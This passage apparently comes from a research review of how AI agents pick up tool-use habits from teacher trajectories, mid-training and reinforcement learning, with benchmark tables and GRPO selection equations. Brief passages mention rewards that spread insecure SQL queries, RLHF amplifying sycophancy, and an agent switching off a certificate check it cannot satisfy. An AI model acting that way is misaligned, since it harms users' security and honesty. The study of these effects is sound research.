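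The difference could matter for over-calling. An unnecessary change to a customer's record is a mistake, but an unnecessary weather query does almost no harm, so a dataset full of weather queries gives the teacher little reason to avoid extra calls and the judge little reason to reject them. Students may carry the habit of over-calling from one setting to the other. This is a guess, but the spread of Beam's questions makes it a reasonable one.

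### Calling tools in a fixed order

Toucan scores how closely the agent's use of the required tools follows the expected sequence. For the policy document, the agent should look at the outline before it adds footnotes to the last three sections, but it could replace the dates before or after adding the footnotes. If the expected sequence put the dates first, a filter that required that sequence would teach the student to replace them first for no reason. The researchers record the order score but don't list it among the criteria for their SFT data, so the teachers mostly determine the order of tool calls in that data.

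Some newer datasets deliberately vary whether tool calls run one after another or in parallel. *UniToolCall* (2026) does this in synthetic examples, which it merges with ten public datasets. Such data would make it easy to test Breunig's suggestion that agents call tools one at a time because their training trajectories do. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with different shares of parallel calls.

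The sequence can also become part of the reward. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from simple verified trajectories, adds more tools and noisy replies, and still scores against the original correct calls. This is a sensible way to make hard tasks with known answers, but the scoring may favour the teacher's route over an equally good alternative. The resulting habit would then look as though reward had selected it, even though the reward was copied from the teacher's calls.

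### Coding trajectories from a teacher

In coding, developers usually record a strong agent at work in a real repository. SWE-smith, an influential example from 2025, starts with a repository whose tests pass, inserts a bug that makes some of them fail, and has a model write an issue about it. A teacher then tries to fix the bug, and the trajectory counts as verified if the tests pass again. SWE-agent-LM-32B, the student that resembled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Oderinwale's comparison, was trained on such data.

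Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, do without the tests. They point a teacher at a random function and tell it vaguely that there is a certain type of problem nearby. The teacher explores and changes something, which produces a patch *P*₁. It then writes up the change as a pull request, and in a fresh session tries to reproduce the change from that description alone, producing *P*₂. The score is

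*r* = |*P*₂ ∩ *P*₁| / |*P*₁|

or the share of the first patch's changed lines that reappear in the second. If the first patch changed ten lines and the second includes six of them, *r* is 0.6.

Surprisingly, this score hardly mattered. With training sets of up to 7,400 examples, students trained on trajectories with *r* = 0 did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as students trained on perfect reproductions. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong attempt demonstrates useful skills, such as finding the relevant code and turning an intention into an edit. If that is right, students at this scale mainly learn the teacher's way of working, and filtering for correct results has little effect on which habits they pick up.

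The commands alone weren't enough, however. A student of GLM-4.5-Air solved 41.0% of the tasks when it trained on 4,200 complete trajectories and 23.0% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the tool calls. The same model without any of this training solves 24.4%. So copying the teacher's commands without its reasons brought no gain in success at all. (Training a reasoning model to act without reasoning may do harm of its own, which could hide a gain from the commands.)

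Reasoning may also explain why the best agent isn't always the best teacher. GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet perform about equally well on SWE-bench Verified, but a student trained on 4,776 Claude trajectories solved only 30.0% of the tasks. Shen and colleagues think GLM's longer and more detailed reasoning makes it the better teacher.

### What transfers between coding tasks

In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models could learn to fix issues without seeing any fixed. They built four simpler tasks: finding a function from a description, finding the code behind an issue, finding everything a function calls, and rewriting a deleted function. In the first three, the agent leaves a comment in the code instead of repairing anything. The teachers were two Claude models and Qwen3-235B. In the table, which shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a loop means the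 same action three times in a row, and SWE-Gym is an older dataset of issue-fixing trajectories.

| Training data | Issues fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | Tests written correctly (SWT-Bench Verified) | Issue-fixing runs without a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.01% | 70.6% |
| SWE-Gym, 491 trajectories | 20.6% | 2.77% | 76.2% |
| Hybrid-Gym, 4,470 trajectories | 32.4% | 16.86% | 98.2% |

Exploring a repository and editing files carried over to tasks the student had never trained on, and the student almost stopped looping. Part of the advantage over SWE-Gym must come from having nine times as many trajectories. But the small dataset also made the student worse at writing tests, perhaps because it had learned to treat every request as a bug to fix. More data of the same type might not repair this.

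Xie and colleagues examined this transfer in smaller experiments on 50 easier issues. The student's performance on issues collapsed when its training trajectories ended with a plan in a message instead of a comment written into a file. Training on single-file programming puzzles didn't transfer either, even after the researchers put the puzzles in a dummy repository with the same tools. The student learned more from long trajectories than from the same number of short ones, though long trajectories also contain more steps to learn from.

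Xie and colleagues found no benefit from training on the same repositories as the test, whereas Shen and colleagues found a clear benefit for Django, a large Python project. Both results could be right, because the training data differed. The Django student trained on 8,000 synthetic trajectories in which a teacher model made its own changes to Django's code, while Xie and colleagues used only 500 trajectories of locating functions.

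### Copying the teacher's manner

Xie and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that student models copy a teacher's habits as well as its skills. They had several models solve the same localisation tasks and trained a student on the successful attempts. Trajectories from Claude and Qwen3-235B improved the student. Trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini made it worse, because o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and made the tool call in the next. The student then wrote turns that contained only reasoning and never called a tool.

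The researchers then joined each piece of reasoning to the call that followed it. The tasks, commands and reasoning stayed the same, and the edited trajectories transferred well. This is strong evidence that the habit came from the data. Frequency matching doesn't fully explain the habit, though, since o3-mini did call tools and a perfect copy would have too. The student may have been especially likely to continue with more reasoning once it had written a turn without a call.

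Student models also pick up habits tied to the harness their teacher worked in. SERA's models learned in SWE-agent, where the editing tool is called `str_replace_editor`. To use them in Claude Code, which has different tools, Shen and colleagues had to write a program that translates tool names, file paths and even the spacing of directory listings. When details didn't match, the model could get stuck, for example by repeatedly checking an edit it had already made correctly. To reduce this kind of dependence, Reflection AI gives the model every tool's full definition in half of Beam's tool-use tasks during reinforcement learning, and makes it look the tools up in the other half.

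It is harder to tell whether a student copies its teacher's choice of commands, because one teacher's choices vary so much from task to task. Xie and colleagues counted the commands that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to explore repositories in a single harness. `grep` made up 31.3% of them when the model had to find a function, 35.4% when it fixed issues and 89.9% when it rewrote a deleted function. It made up 5.3% when the model built a library from scratch, although the percentages for that task would fit a sample of only 19 commands. A student trained mostly on rewriting functions might therefore copy its teacher faithfully and still use `grep` far more than the teacher does when fixing issues.

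Reflection AI began Beam's agentic training with trajectories from an earlier version of the same model, so the habits Beam copied may have come from reinforcement learning.

Oderinwale's single student-teacher pair remains the best evidence on command style, but Shen and colleagues have trained students that would allow a better test. They trained one Qwen3-32B student on trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air and another on trajectories from GLM-4.6, using the same repositories and method, and trained other students on Claude's trajectories. Someone could run all these students and teachers on the same issues in SWE-agent and count their commands. If each student's choices are closer to its own teacher's than to the other teachers', and solve rates don't explain the pattern, then students copy command style as well as skill.

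## Agentic mid-training in open-weight models

Most of the student models in the last section learned from fewer than 120,000 teacher trajectories during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers now also train models on trajectories before SFT, in much larger amounts. ROME, a coding agent introduced in *Let It Flow* (2025), trained on about 300 billion tokens of trajectories before its SFT.

During mid-training, a model isn't an assistant yet. It still learns by predicting the next token, and the agent trajectories are usually mixed with ordinary documents, source code and worked reasoning. A habit found in a base model may therefore come from this stage rather than from the web.

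The stage goes by several names. *Let It Flow* calls it continual pre-training, Reflection AI calls it midtraining, and Yandex treats it as the last part of pretraining for its AliceAI model. The same data can also be used in more than one stage. ROME's developers, for example, used one collection of code for both continual pre-training and post-training. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model learned tool use "in pretraining" or "in post-training" unless they also know what data it saw and when.

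When developers say that agentic mid-training works, they could mean that it makes the finished agent succeed more often, gives it particular habits, or makes later reinforcement learning work better. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agent could solve more tasks while searching and testing exactly as before.

### Recipes and amounts

The table shows the size of this stage in six projects. The figures for AgentFounder and daVinci-Dev come from *MidTool*. AgentFounder is a research agent that Alibaba presented in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), and daVinci-Dev is a dataset for coding agents. *MidTool* also notes that GLM-4.5's developers mid-trained it on code from whole repositories and on long-context reasoning and agent data.

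| Project | Tokens | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFounder | 300 billion | Web text and synthetic data for research agents |
| ROME | About 500 billion, then about 300 billion | Coding tasks made from issues and pull requests, with some general text; then teacher trajectories |
| daVinci-Dev | 73.1 billion | Pull requests and synthetic data |
| Beam | 850 billion, then 100 billion | 45% coding, 30% science and mathematics, 15% general knowledge, 10% earlier pretraining data; then mostly long documents and earlier data |
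| AliceAI | 280 billion | Reasoning traces and tool-use trajectories |
| MidTool | 20.3 billion | Web pages, PDFs, code and tool definitions, with synthetic questions and trajectories |

Tool use makes up only a small part of most of these totals. In AliceAI's final stage, for example, the two tool-use collections whose sizes Yandex gives total about 8 billion of the 280 billion tokens. ROME's second stage is the exception because it consists of trajectories. However, *Let It Flow* describes only 30 billion tokens of agentic data in detail, so the developers probably repeated that data or added trajectories from elsewhere.

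### Turning pull requests into exercises

ROME's developers started with about a million GitHub repositories, chosen for their stars, forks and active contributors. They kept closed issues together with the merged pull requests that resolved them, and turned these pairs into four kinds of exercise:

- Given an issue and the repository's structure, name the files that need editing.
- Given the issue and the relevant code, write the fix as blocks of text to find and replace.
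- Given the issue and the fixed code, write tests for the fix.
- Given a review comment, write the code change that came next.

In the last kind, a reviewer might comment that a function crashes on an empty list, and the author's next commit adds a check. The comment is treated as feedback and the commit as the response, so a long review becomes a chain of these pairs. Like the review comments in The Stack v2, these chains show revisions but not how the author found the right line or whether they ran the tests.

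A larger model also wrote reasoning for the first three kinds of exercise. The developers kept a generated fix only if its text was similar enough to the fix the project had merged. This filter could reject a correct fix that took a different approach, so it favours the way people in those projects solved the problem.

For ROME's second stage, teacher models such as Qwen3-Coder-480B and Claude worked in simulated environments, including file systems and an online shop. The developers kept attempts in which the teacher corrected its own mistake, which Toucan's filter would often have discarded. During the later SFT, they did not train the model to produce any turn that caused an error, much as OpenCUA's training skipped the mistakes in its human recordings.

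The finished ROME solves 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but only after SFT and reinforcement learning, so that score doesn't show how much mid-training contributed.

### Beam's software and terminal data

Reflection AI also built its software data from issues, pull requests and commits. For each commit, it had a model write the task that the commit completes, then paired the task with the changed files and the files they depend on. The answers come in several forms, including standard diffs and Bash commands, so that Beam learns more than one way to edit. That should make it less dependent on one editing tool than SERA's students, which had trouble outside the harness their teacher used.

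A commit doesn't record any searching, so Reflection AI wrote and added examples that inspect a repository's files, look up where a function is defined and used, and make edits as the code becomes clearer. If Beam looks around before it edits, it may have learned to do so from these examples.

The terminal data comes in two forms. The first starts from online questions that have an accepted answer. A model rewrites each question, which is then answered from scratch without access to the accepted answer. Graders score the result for fidelity, correctness, completeness and methodology, and keep valid answers even when their approach differs from the original.

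An agent could pick up shell commands from question-and-answer sites this way. The listed criteria don't include security, so an answer that fixes a permission error with `chmod 777` might pass. But that shortcut could have come from the model that wrote the new answer rather than from the original post.

The other form consists of executable tasks, each with a starting state, a hidden test and a reference solution. The company wrote them from its own list of terminal skills, which includes the standard commands and common options for each skill. The tests check only the outcome, so they don't enforce those commands. Still, the list could make some commands much more common in the training data than they are on the web. If Beam prefers a particular `grep` option, that preference could as plausibly come from the list as from anything programmers wrote.

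Reflection AI used many open models to write, solve and check this material so that no single model's quirks would dominate. It also tested each new data source in small runs that took half their data from an established mixture and half from the new source. Its account of mid-training gives no scores for those runs, so Beam shows what developers do in 2026 but not how much these practices help.

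### With and without the stage

The clearest evidence comes from *MidTool*, which trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B base models with and without mid-training, then gave them all the same SFT and 64 steps of reinforcement learning.

About half of their 20.3 billion tokens is filtered web pages, PDFs and code. Another 7.7 billion tokens are questions and trajectories that Qwen3-235B wrote from those documents. In one example, a guide to installing OpenVPN on an old version of Ubuntu becomes a session in which the agent updates the system, installs the packages and writes the configuration. The guide supplies the procedure, while the model supplies the tool calls and the conversation. (The guide's own header marks it as deprecated, which didn't keep it out of the data.)

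The remaining 1.8 billion tokens are trajectories based on real tool definitions, mostly written by GPT-5-family models, along with recorded runs in synthetic environments and an existing NVIDIA dataset.

The researchers tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with a simulated user, and on MCP-Universe, where the agent works with real MCP servers.

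| Model and training | Function calling, overall | τ²-bench, first attempt | MCP-Universe, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT | 39.73% | 8.54% | 1.68% |
| 4B, mid-training + SFT | 50.25% | 12.23% | 5.03% |
| 4B, SFT + reinforcement learning | 39.51% | 13.04% | 2.23% |
| 4B, mid-training + SFT + reinforcement learning | 54.18% | 19.96% | 10.06% |
| 8B, SFT | 47.62% | 10.43% | 3.35% |
| 8B, mid-training + SFT | 51.12% | 14.75% | 3.91% |
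| 8B, SFT + reinforcement learning | 45.79% | 17.63% | 5.03% |
| 8B, mid-training + SFT + reinforcement learning | 55.12% | 21.31% | 9.50% |

Mid-training raised the overall score in all 12 comparisons, though some of the gains were tiny. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a set of 179 tasks, so the 8B model's improvement after SFT would have been from six tasks to seven. Despite the higher overall scores, the mid-trained 8B model did worse on τ²-bench's telecom tasks than the 8B model without mid-training, both before and after reinforcement learning. Every version scored zero on MCP-Universe's web-search tasks. Still, such consistent overall gains are unlikely to be due to luck, and they are good evidence that mid-training can make a small agent more successful.

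*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from mid-training Qwen3 models of several sizes, using data in which every tool is simulated. A language model starts with a field such as financial trading and generates a speciality within it, then a task, and then a tool for that task, such as an option-price calculator. This process produced 73,883 tools and 79,925 tasks. When the agent calls a tool, a program checks the basic format of the arguments, and a language model checks the rest and writes the reply.

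The simulation is fairly accurate. The researchers tested it on 161 calls to tools from an existing benchmark, where they knew the correct replies, and it matched 151 of them. They also found that training on simulated tools improved results on several tool-use benchmarks, including some with real APIs, so at least part of what a model learns this way carries over to real tools.

Yandex compared AliceAI before and after its final 280-billion-token stage, giving both versions the same cold start:

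| Benchmark | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenHands) | 31.0% | 54.2% |
| VitaBench (user and service tasks) | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| τ²-bench | 69.1% | 73.8% |
| Function calling | 67.8% | 69.2% |

That stage mixes reasoning traces with tool use, so the table doesn't show which helped. Other results in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* suggest that both matter. An early version trained on reasoning without tool use did much worse on most agentic tests than a Qwen base model with the same cold start, and adding tool-use trajectories narrowed the gap substantially. In separate experiments, the software-engineering data added 3 points on the company's software-engineering evaluation, and the search trajectories added about 3 points on BrowseComp-Plus. If those gains are representative, most of the 23-point jump on SWE-bench Verified came from something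 else, probably the reasoning data.

### Whether reinforcement learning works better afterwards

A mid-trained model could finish reinforcement learning with a higher score just because it started with a higher one. If mid-training also makes reinforcement learning more effective, a mid-trained model's score should rise more during reinforcement learning than the score of a model that skipped mid-training.

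By that test, the results in *MidTool* are mostly favourable. Reinforcement learning added more after mid-training than without it in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the 8B model on τ²-bench, which gained 6.6 points from reinforcement learning after mid-training and 7.2 without mid-training. On function calling, reinforcement learning lowered the scores of the models without mid-training by 0.2 and 1.8 points, but raised those of the mid-trained models by 3.9 and 4.0.

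The biggest contrast is on MCP-Universe, where the two mid-trained models went from solving about 9 tasks to 18 and from 7 to 17, while the other two gained one and three. Nearly all of the mid-trained models' gains were in financial analysis, so they may have learned one new skill rather than improved generally.

A better start could help because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a task, a group of 16 attempts, the size used in these experiments, has about a 15% chance of containing a success. At a success rate of 5%, the chance is 56%. Mid-training could therefore make many more groups useful even if it didn't change how the model learns from each one.

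The reward curves fit this explanation. The mid-trained models started with higher reward and improved faster at first, but the models without mid-training had nearly caught up by the end. So within the training environments, the models without mid-training eventually learned through reinforcement learning much of what the others had learned in mid-training, as the convergence objection predicts. However, the gap between the two groups remained on the three benchmarks.

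The mid-training data included recorded runs from Agent World Model, a set of machine-written tool environments, and reinforcement learning then used environments from the same project. Some of the early advantage may therefore have come from familiarity with that type of environment. A cleaner test would leave those recordings out of mid-training or use a different set of environments for reinforcement learning.

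Yandex's comparison supports the same conclusion. It pretrained models with and without agentic data, gave them the same cold start, and then trained them by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The model with agentic data trained more stably and reached a higher level. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports this in one sentence and gives no scores or curves, so we can't tell how large the difference was or how much of it existed before reinforcement learning began.

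### Is the gain only familiarity with the format?

A sceptic could say that mid-training only gets models used to the layout of a tool call. The ASAP results for different log formats show that format can matter a great deal. Yandex recommends that anyone who trains AliceAI further use the chat template from its pretraining, so that the formats match.

The design of the *MidTool* experiments rules out the simplest version of this objection. Every model, including those without mid-training, went through SFT on 100,000 tool-use examples before any test. The mid-training trajectories were also in a plain chat layout without the special markers assistants normally use.

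The researchers also replaced the 4B model's mid-training data while keeping the SFT the same. In the table, the generic mixture is about 20 billion tokens of Dolmino, Olmo 3's mid-training data. The three rows below it use parts of the MidTool data. The MCP-Universe scores here are averages that give credit for partly completed tasks.

| Mid-training data, before the same SFT | Function calling, overall | τ²-bench, first attempt | MCP-Universe, average score |
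|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.73% | 8.54% | 13.20 |
| Generic mixture | 43.10% | 7.37% | 5.41 |
| Filtered documents and code only | 42.30% | 7.30% | 12.20 |
| Documents + trajectories from tool definitions | 47.59% | 4.23% | 6.80 |
| Documents + questions and trajectories from documents | 44.66% | 8.99% | 8.46 |
| Full mixture | 50.25% | 12.23% | 18.66 |

Extra training on general text doesn't explain the gains, because the generic mixture helped only a little with function calling and lowered the other two scores. The trajectories from tool definitions are a better test of the objection, because they contain the most direct practice in writing calls. They raised function calling by nearly 8 points but halved the τ²-bench score. Practice with the format therefore probably explains part of the function-calling gain, but it can't easily explain why the full mixture also helps with long customer-service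 conversations.

The smaller differences in this table are uncertain because the paper reports only one result per mixture and the mixtures differ in size, from about 11 billion tokens for the documents alone to 20.3 billion for everything. Oddly, two ingredients that each lower the MCP-Universe score raise it when combined. The researchers conclude that the ingredients complement each other, but chance could also be involved.

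A harder objection to answer is that the mid-trained models may have improved only because they saw more tool use. They trained on billions of tokens of questions and trajectories in addition to the 100,000 SFT examples that every model received. To show that the timing matters, a researcher would have to give one model those trajectories in mid-training and another the same trajectories during SFT. *MidTool* leaves open whether more SFT data could replace mid-training, and the AliceAI comparisons don't resolve this either, because both versions had the same cold start.

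### Little evidence about particular habits

The benchmarks in these studies measure whether an agent succeeds but capture very little about how it does the task. The best evidence for new habits is still the checkpoint study in the section on base models, where editing and testing became more common during a stage that added trajectories but also lengthened the context.

*MidTool* also reports the function-calling leaderboard's hallucination score, which mainly measures whether a model avoids calling tools that don't fit the request. After SFT, the mid-trained models scored 3.5 and 5.2 points lower than the models that skipped mid-training, so they may have become slightly too ready to call tools. After reinforcement learning, they scored 4.9 and 11.4 points higher. If the first difference reflects a habit that mid-training created, reinforcement learning more than reversed it.

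In a small pilot in the same paper, the researchers mid-trained Gemma 3 4B, a model that can process images, on the text-only MidTool data. Here too, the model called tools more often than a version without this mid-training. On a benchmark of visual tasks, the share of successful calls rose from 59% to 72%, but the average score for the answers barely moved, from 0.057 to 0.066. Using tools more with so little benefit looks more like a habit than anything in the main results, but the evidence comes from one small model, and the paper doesn't report how many calls either version made.

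ROME's developers mention a related effect from their SFT experiments, where training on reasoning data without any tool use tended to make the agent repeat tool calls or make redundant ones. They give no figures, but if the effect is real, an agent can pick up a tool-use habit from data that contains no tool use.

The trajectories in Yandex's search data contain no quick lookups, so a model trained on them might learn to keep searching after it has found the answer. To build each question, the company's pipeline takes an entity named on a web page, searches for a new document using that entity, picks a related entity from that document, and repeats this up to ten times. The finished question asks the agent to trace the chain backwards and is designed to need at least eight searches. In Yandex's tests, two strong open models took 9.5 and 12 steps on average. BrowseComp-Plus also consists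 of hard research questions, so a higher score on it can't show whether a model has learned to over-search, but counting the model's searches on easy questions could.

The MidTool data and models are public, so a researcher could run the versions with and without mid-training on the same coding tasks and count how often each one lists files, searches and runs tests. About 11% of the tool calls in the MidTool data run code or shell commands or manage servers, so the data should contain some examples for a model to imitate. Counting before and after reinforcement learning would also show whether the habits last.

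Even a clear result wouldn't necessarily mean that the model had copied people. AliceAI's agentic data includes trajectories from Yandex's own reinforcement-learning runs, so some of the base model's habits may have originated in those runs.

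## How reinforcement learning raises, freezes or removes a habit

Reinforcement learning can make a copied habit more common, freeze it near its initial frequency, or remove it. Two groups have proposed equations that predict the outcome from the habit's initial frequency and how much reward it earns.

### Beam's rule

Reflection AI found that Beam's behaviours after SFT helped predict its behaviours after reinforcement learning, but how common each behaviour was could change dramatically during reinforcement learning. To predict the change, it borrowed the idea from population genetics that a gene variant spreads according to how common it is and how much it helps its carriers.

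The rule uses log-odds. If π is a behaviour's prevalence, its log-odds are *L* = ln(π / (1 − π)), which is 0 at a prevalence of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. During training with GRPO, the log-odds change at the rate

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2κη*g*π(1 − π)

Here *g*, the behaviour's selective advantage, is the number of within-group standard deviations by which attempts with the behaviour outscore attempts without it. The constant κη describes how fast a training recipe learns. Reflection AI fitted κη on one completed run and reused it for others.

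The formula follows from GRPO's advantages, which average zero within a group. If attempts with the behaviour make up a share π of the group and score *g* higher than the rest, their average advantage is *g*(1 − π) and that of the rest is −*g*π. Multiplying the first advantage by the share π gives a total push towards the behaviour proportional to *g*π(1 − π). Together, the alternatives get an equally large push down, which is why the formula has a 2.

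Training raises the behaviour if *g* is positive, removes it if *g* is negative and freezes it if *g* is close to zero. If an agent runs `git status` in 80% of its attempts and this doesn't affect its reward, the rule predicts that it will still do so 80% of the time after training.

A reward that ignores security doesn't necessarily freeze an insecure habit, because *g* depends on the rewards attempts receive, whatever the developer intended. In the SafeSQL experiment described earlier, insecure queries became much more common under such a reward. If they made the right answer easier to reach, their *g* was positive.

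Reflection AI measured π and *g* before reinforcement learning, using a few dozen groups of scored attempts. It reports that the rule then predicted whether a misbehaviour would rise or fall under different reward functions. The company used these predictions to design filters and reward changes against habits such as unnecessary formatting. These are writing habits, so the rule still needs to be tested on tool use.

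The most extensive test is of a companion equation for the reward itself:

d*R*/d*t* = κησ

where *R* is the average reward and σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Across 318 training runs, the gains predicted by this equation had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast had a correlation of 0.46. It used only the pass@k ceiling, which is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. This is good evidence that the spread of rewards at the start helps to predict how much reward will rise, but it doesn't directly test the rule about habits.

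### PRIOR's theorem and a worked example

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive a similar rule for whether a model uses tools at all. For one question, let *I* be the chance that an attempt calls a tool, *C* the accuracy of attempts that do, and *D* the accuracy of attempts that don't. Under outcome-only training,

d*I*/d*t* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)

The proof assumes an idealised form of training. Each small step multiplies the probability of every successful attempt by the same factor, slightly above 1, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Failed attempts lose probability, so tool use becomes more common only if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them. Hu and colleagues note that GRPO doesn't update probabilities in exactly this way.

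*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches the same form while studying a different problem, a model's tendency to agree with false statements. It finds that under weak optimisation, the rate of a behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. When each attempt either shows the behaviour or doesn't, and the reward is 1 or 0, that covariance is exactly *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*).

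Suppose that *I* = 0.5, *C* = 0.4 and *D* = 0.6 for some question. Out of 100 attempts, 50 use tools and 20 of those succeed, while 50 use no tools and 30 of those succeed. Tool use starts to fall at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 per unit of training time. Solving the equations gives these values:

| Training time | Share using tools (*I*) | Accuracy with tools (*C*) | Accuracy without tools (*D*) |
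|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| In the limit | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

Tool use falls but doesn't disappear. Training removes the failures among attempts with and without tools, so the gap in accuracy closes and tool use stops falling. The probability of every successful attempt grows by the same factor, so the ratio of 20 successes with tools to 30 without them stays the same, and *I*, the share of attempts that use tools, ends at 20/50 = 0.4.

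Real training can push tool use much lower, as it did in an experiment by Hu and colleagues that the next section covers. The theorem treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to avoid tools on one question can make it avoid them on others.

We can apply Beam's rule to the same numbers. Half of all attempts succeed, so the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 and *g* is −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. Tool use would keep falling towards zero if *g* stayed at −0.4, but *g* should shrink in magnitude as the failures disappear. The initial *g* is therefore a better guide to whether a habit will grow or fade than to how common it will end up.

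### Rare habits and nearly universal ones

The two rules differ in what they predict for rare habits. In terms of log-odds, PRIOR's rule becomes d*L*/d*t* = *C* − *D*, so a habit's log-odds rise equally fast however rare it is. Beam's rule keeps the factor π(1 − π), so change is very slow when a habit is rare or nearly universal. The table compares how long a useful habit takes to reach a prevalence of 50%, assuming its advantage stays constant. Each column is scaled so that the time from a starting prevalence of 10% equals 1.

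| Starting prevalence | PRIOR's rule | Beam's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 76 |

Beam's rule is more realistic here because GRPO learns only from the attempts it samples, whereas PRIOR's idealised update adjusts the probability of every possible attempt, including those the model never makes. Beam's rule also implies that harmful habits are hard to remove once they are nearly universal. Reducing one from 99% to 50% takes about eight times as long as reducing it from 90% to 50%. If every attempt opens with `ls`, as in the example in the first section, the habit doesn't change at all under this rule.

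Beam's rule predicts that any habit with a positive *g* will grow, however slowly, but this may not hold for very rare habits. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found that reinforcement learning can make a useful but rare action even rarer. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games in which a key usually opens a chest, but only a hammer works if the lock has changed. In these games, the hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. They varied how often the pretraining games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point.

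Through reinforcement learning with small groups of attempts, 9 of 10 models learned the switch when it had appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the games, but no model learned it in any of 90 runs when it had appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. Training also cut the small probability these models gave to the hammer by a quarter to a half. The key usually earned the reward, so training made the key more likely even where the hammer would have been better. Neither equation includes this effect, because both predict a habit's future only from its own reward, not from what the model learns in other situations.

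The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch to the hammer and win. One run in ten learned the switch with about 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80. The total number of attempts was a worse predictor. Most models that made 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 or 16 learned the switch, but only one in ten did when the same number of attempts came in groups of 256, because there were far fewer groups to learn from.

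More training also worked in some cases that had seemed hopeless. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions. When reinforcement learning seems unable to discover an action, a longer run may therefore be enough.

To apply this count to an agent, suppose it uses a debugger in 1% of its attempts and half of those succeed. About 39 of 1,000 groups of eight attempts would then contain a success with the debugger. That is close to the threshold in the game, but a real agent's threshold could be very different. The models that played the game had at most 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues couldn't repeat the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 because it didn't play whole games reliably.

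### Seeding a behaviour before rewarding it

If a behaviour never occurs, both equations give a rate of change of zero. Reflection AI came close to this case with Beam. The company wanted the model to abstain when it couldn't answer a factual question, but the model rarely did, so the company added abstentions to the SFT data before rewarding them.

The company ran an earlier version of Beam, which had already learned to abstain through reinforcement learning, on each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. It took abstentions from questions that this version mostly declined and never answered correctly, and correct answers from questions that it mostly answered and never got wrong. About two thirds of the final examples were abstentions, and the rest were correct answers.

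Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model has a better than even chance of being right. Reflection AI discarded questions on which all 16 sampled responses earned the same reward, since they give GRPO no training signal. From the remaining questions with low average rewards, it kept only those where at least one response was an abstention.

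During training, the rate of confident errors fell, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. Before this training, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort. Afterwards, the figure was 12%. A second run without the seeded examples would show how much these results depended on them.

For an agent, abstaining means asking for a missing argument or, when it can't get a certificate, reporting that rather than switching off the check. Showing it examples of this might not be enough. If stopping earns the same zero reward as failing, training would leave the habit unchanged on tasks where every attempt fails and weaken it where guessing sometimes works. Beam's partial reward for abstaining avoids this.

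### The case that reward only selects

If reinforcement learning can only make existing behaviours more frequent, perhaps it just chooses among behaviours the model has copied. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining models on known mixtures of data and then using reinforcement learning to train them on grade-school maths problems. The mixtures contained worked solutions in up to three formats: two styles of program, from the datasets TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary prose.

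In every mixture, reinforcement learning quickly made one format dominant and suppressed the others. The dominant format was usually the one in which the model was most accurate to begin with, but it wasn't always the most common. One 150-million-parameter model started with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively.

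When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with similar shares of TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 solutions but ended up using OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start. Its final accuracy was lower than the other model's. A simple reading of both equations would predict the opposite shift, but the equations compare attempts at the same question, while these accuracies are averages over all questions, so the selective advantage within each question may have differed. The result still shows that prevalence and average accuracy aren't always enough to predict which habit will take over.

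The format a model settled on also depended on its size. The 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM programs, while a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same data settled on prose. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model helped preserve the other formats. With the penalty ten times as strong, the smaller model still gave some solutions in prose, and its final accuracy was about the same.

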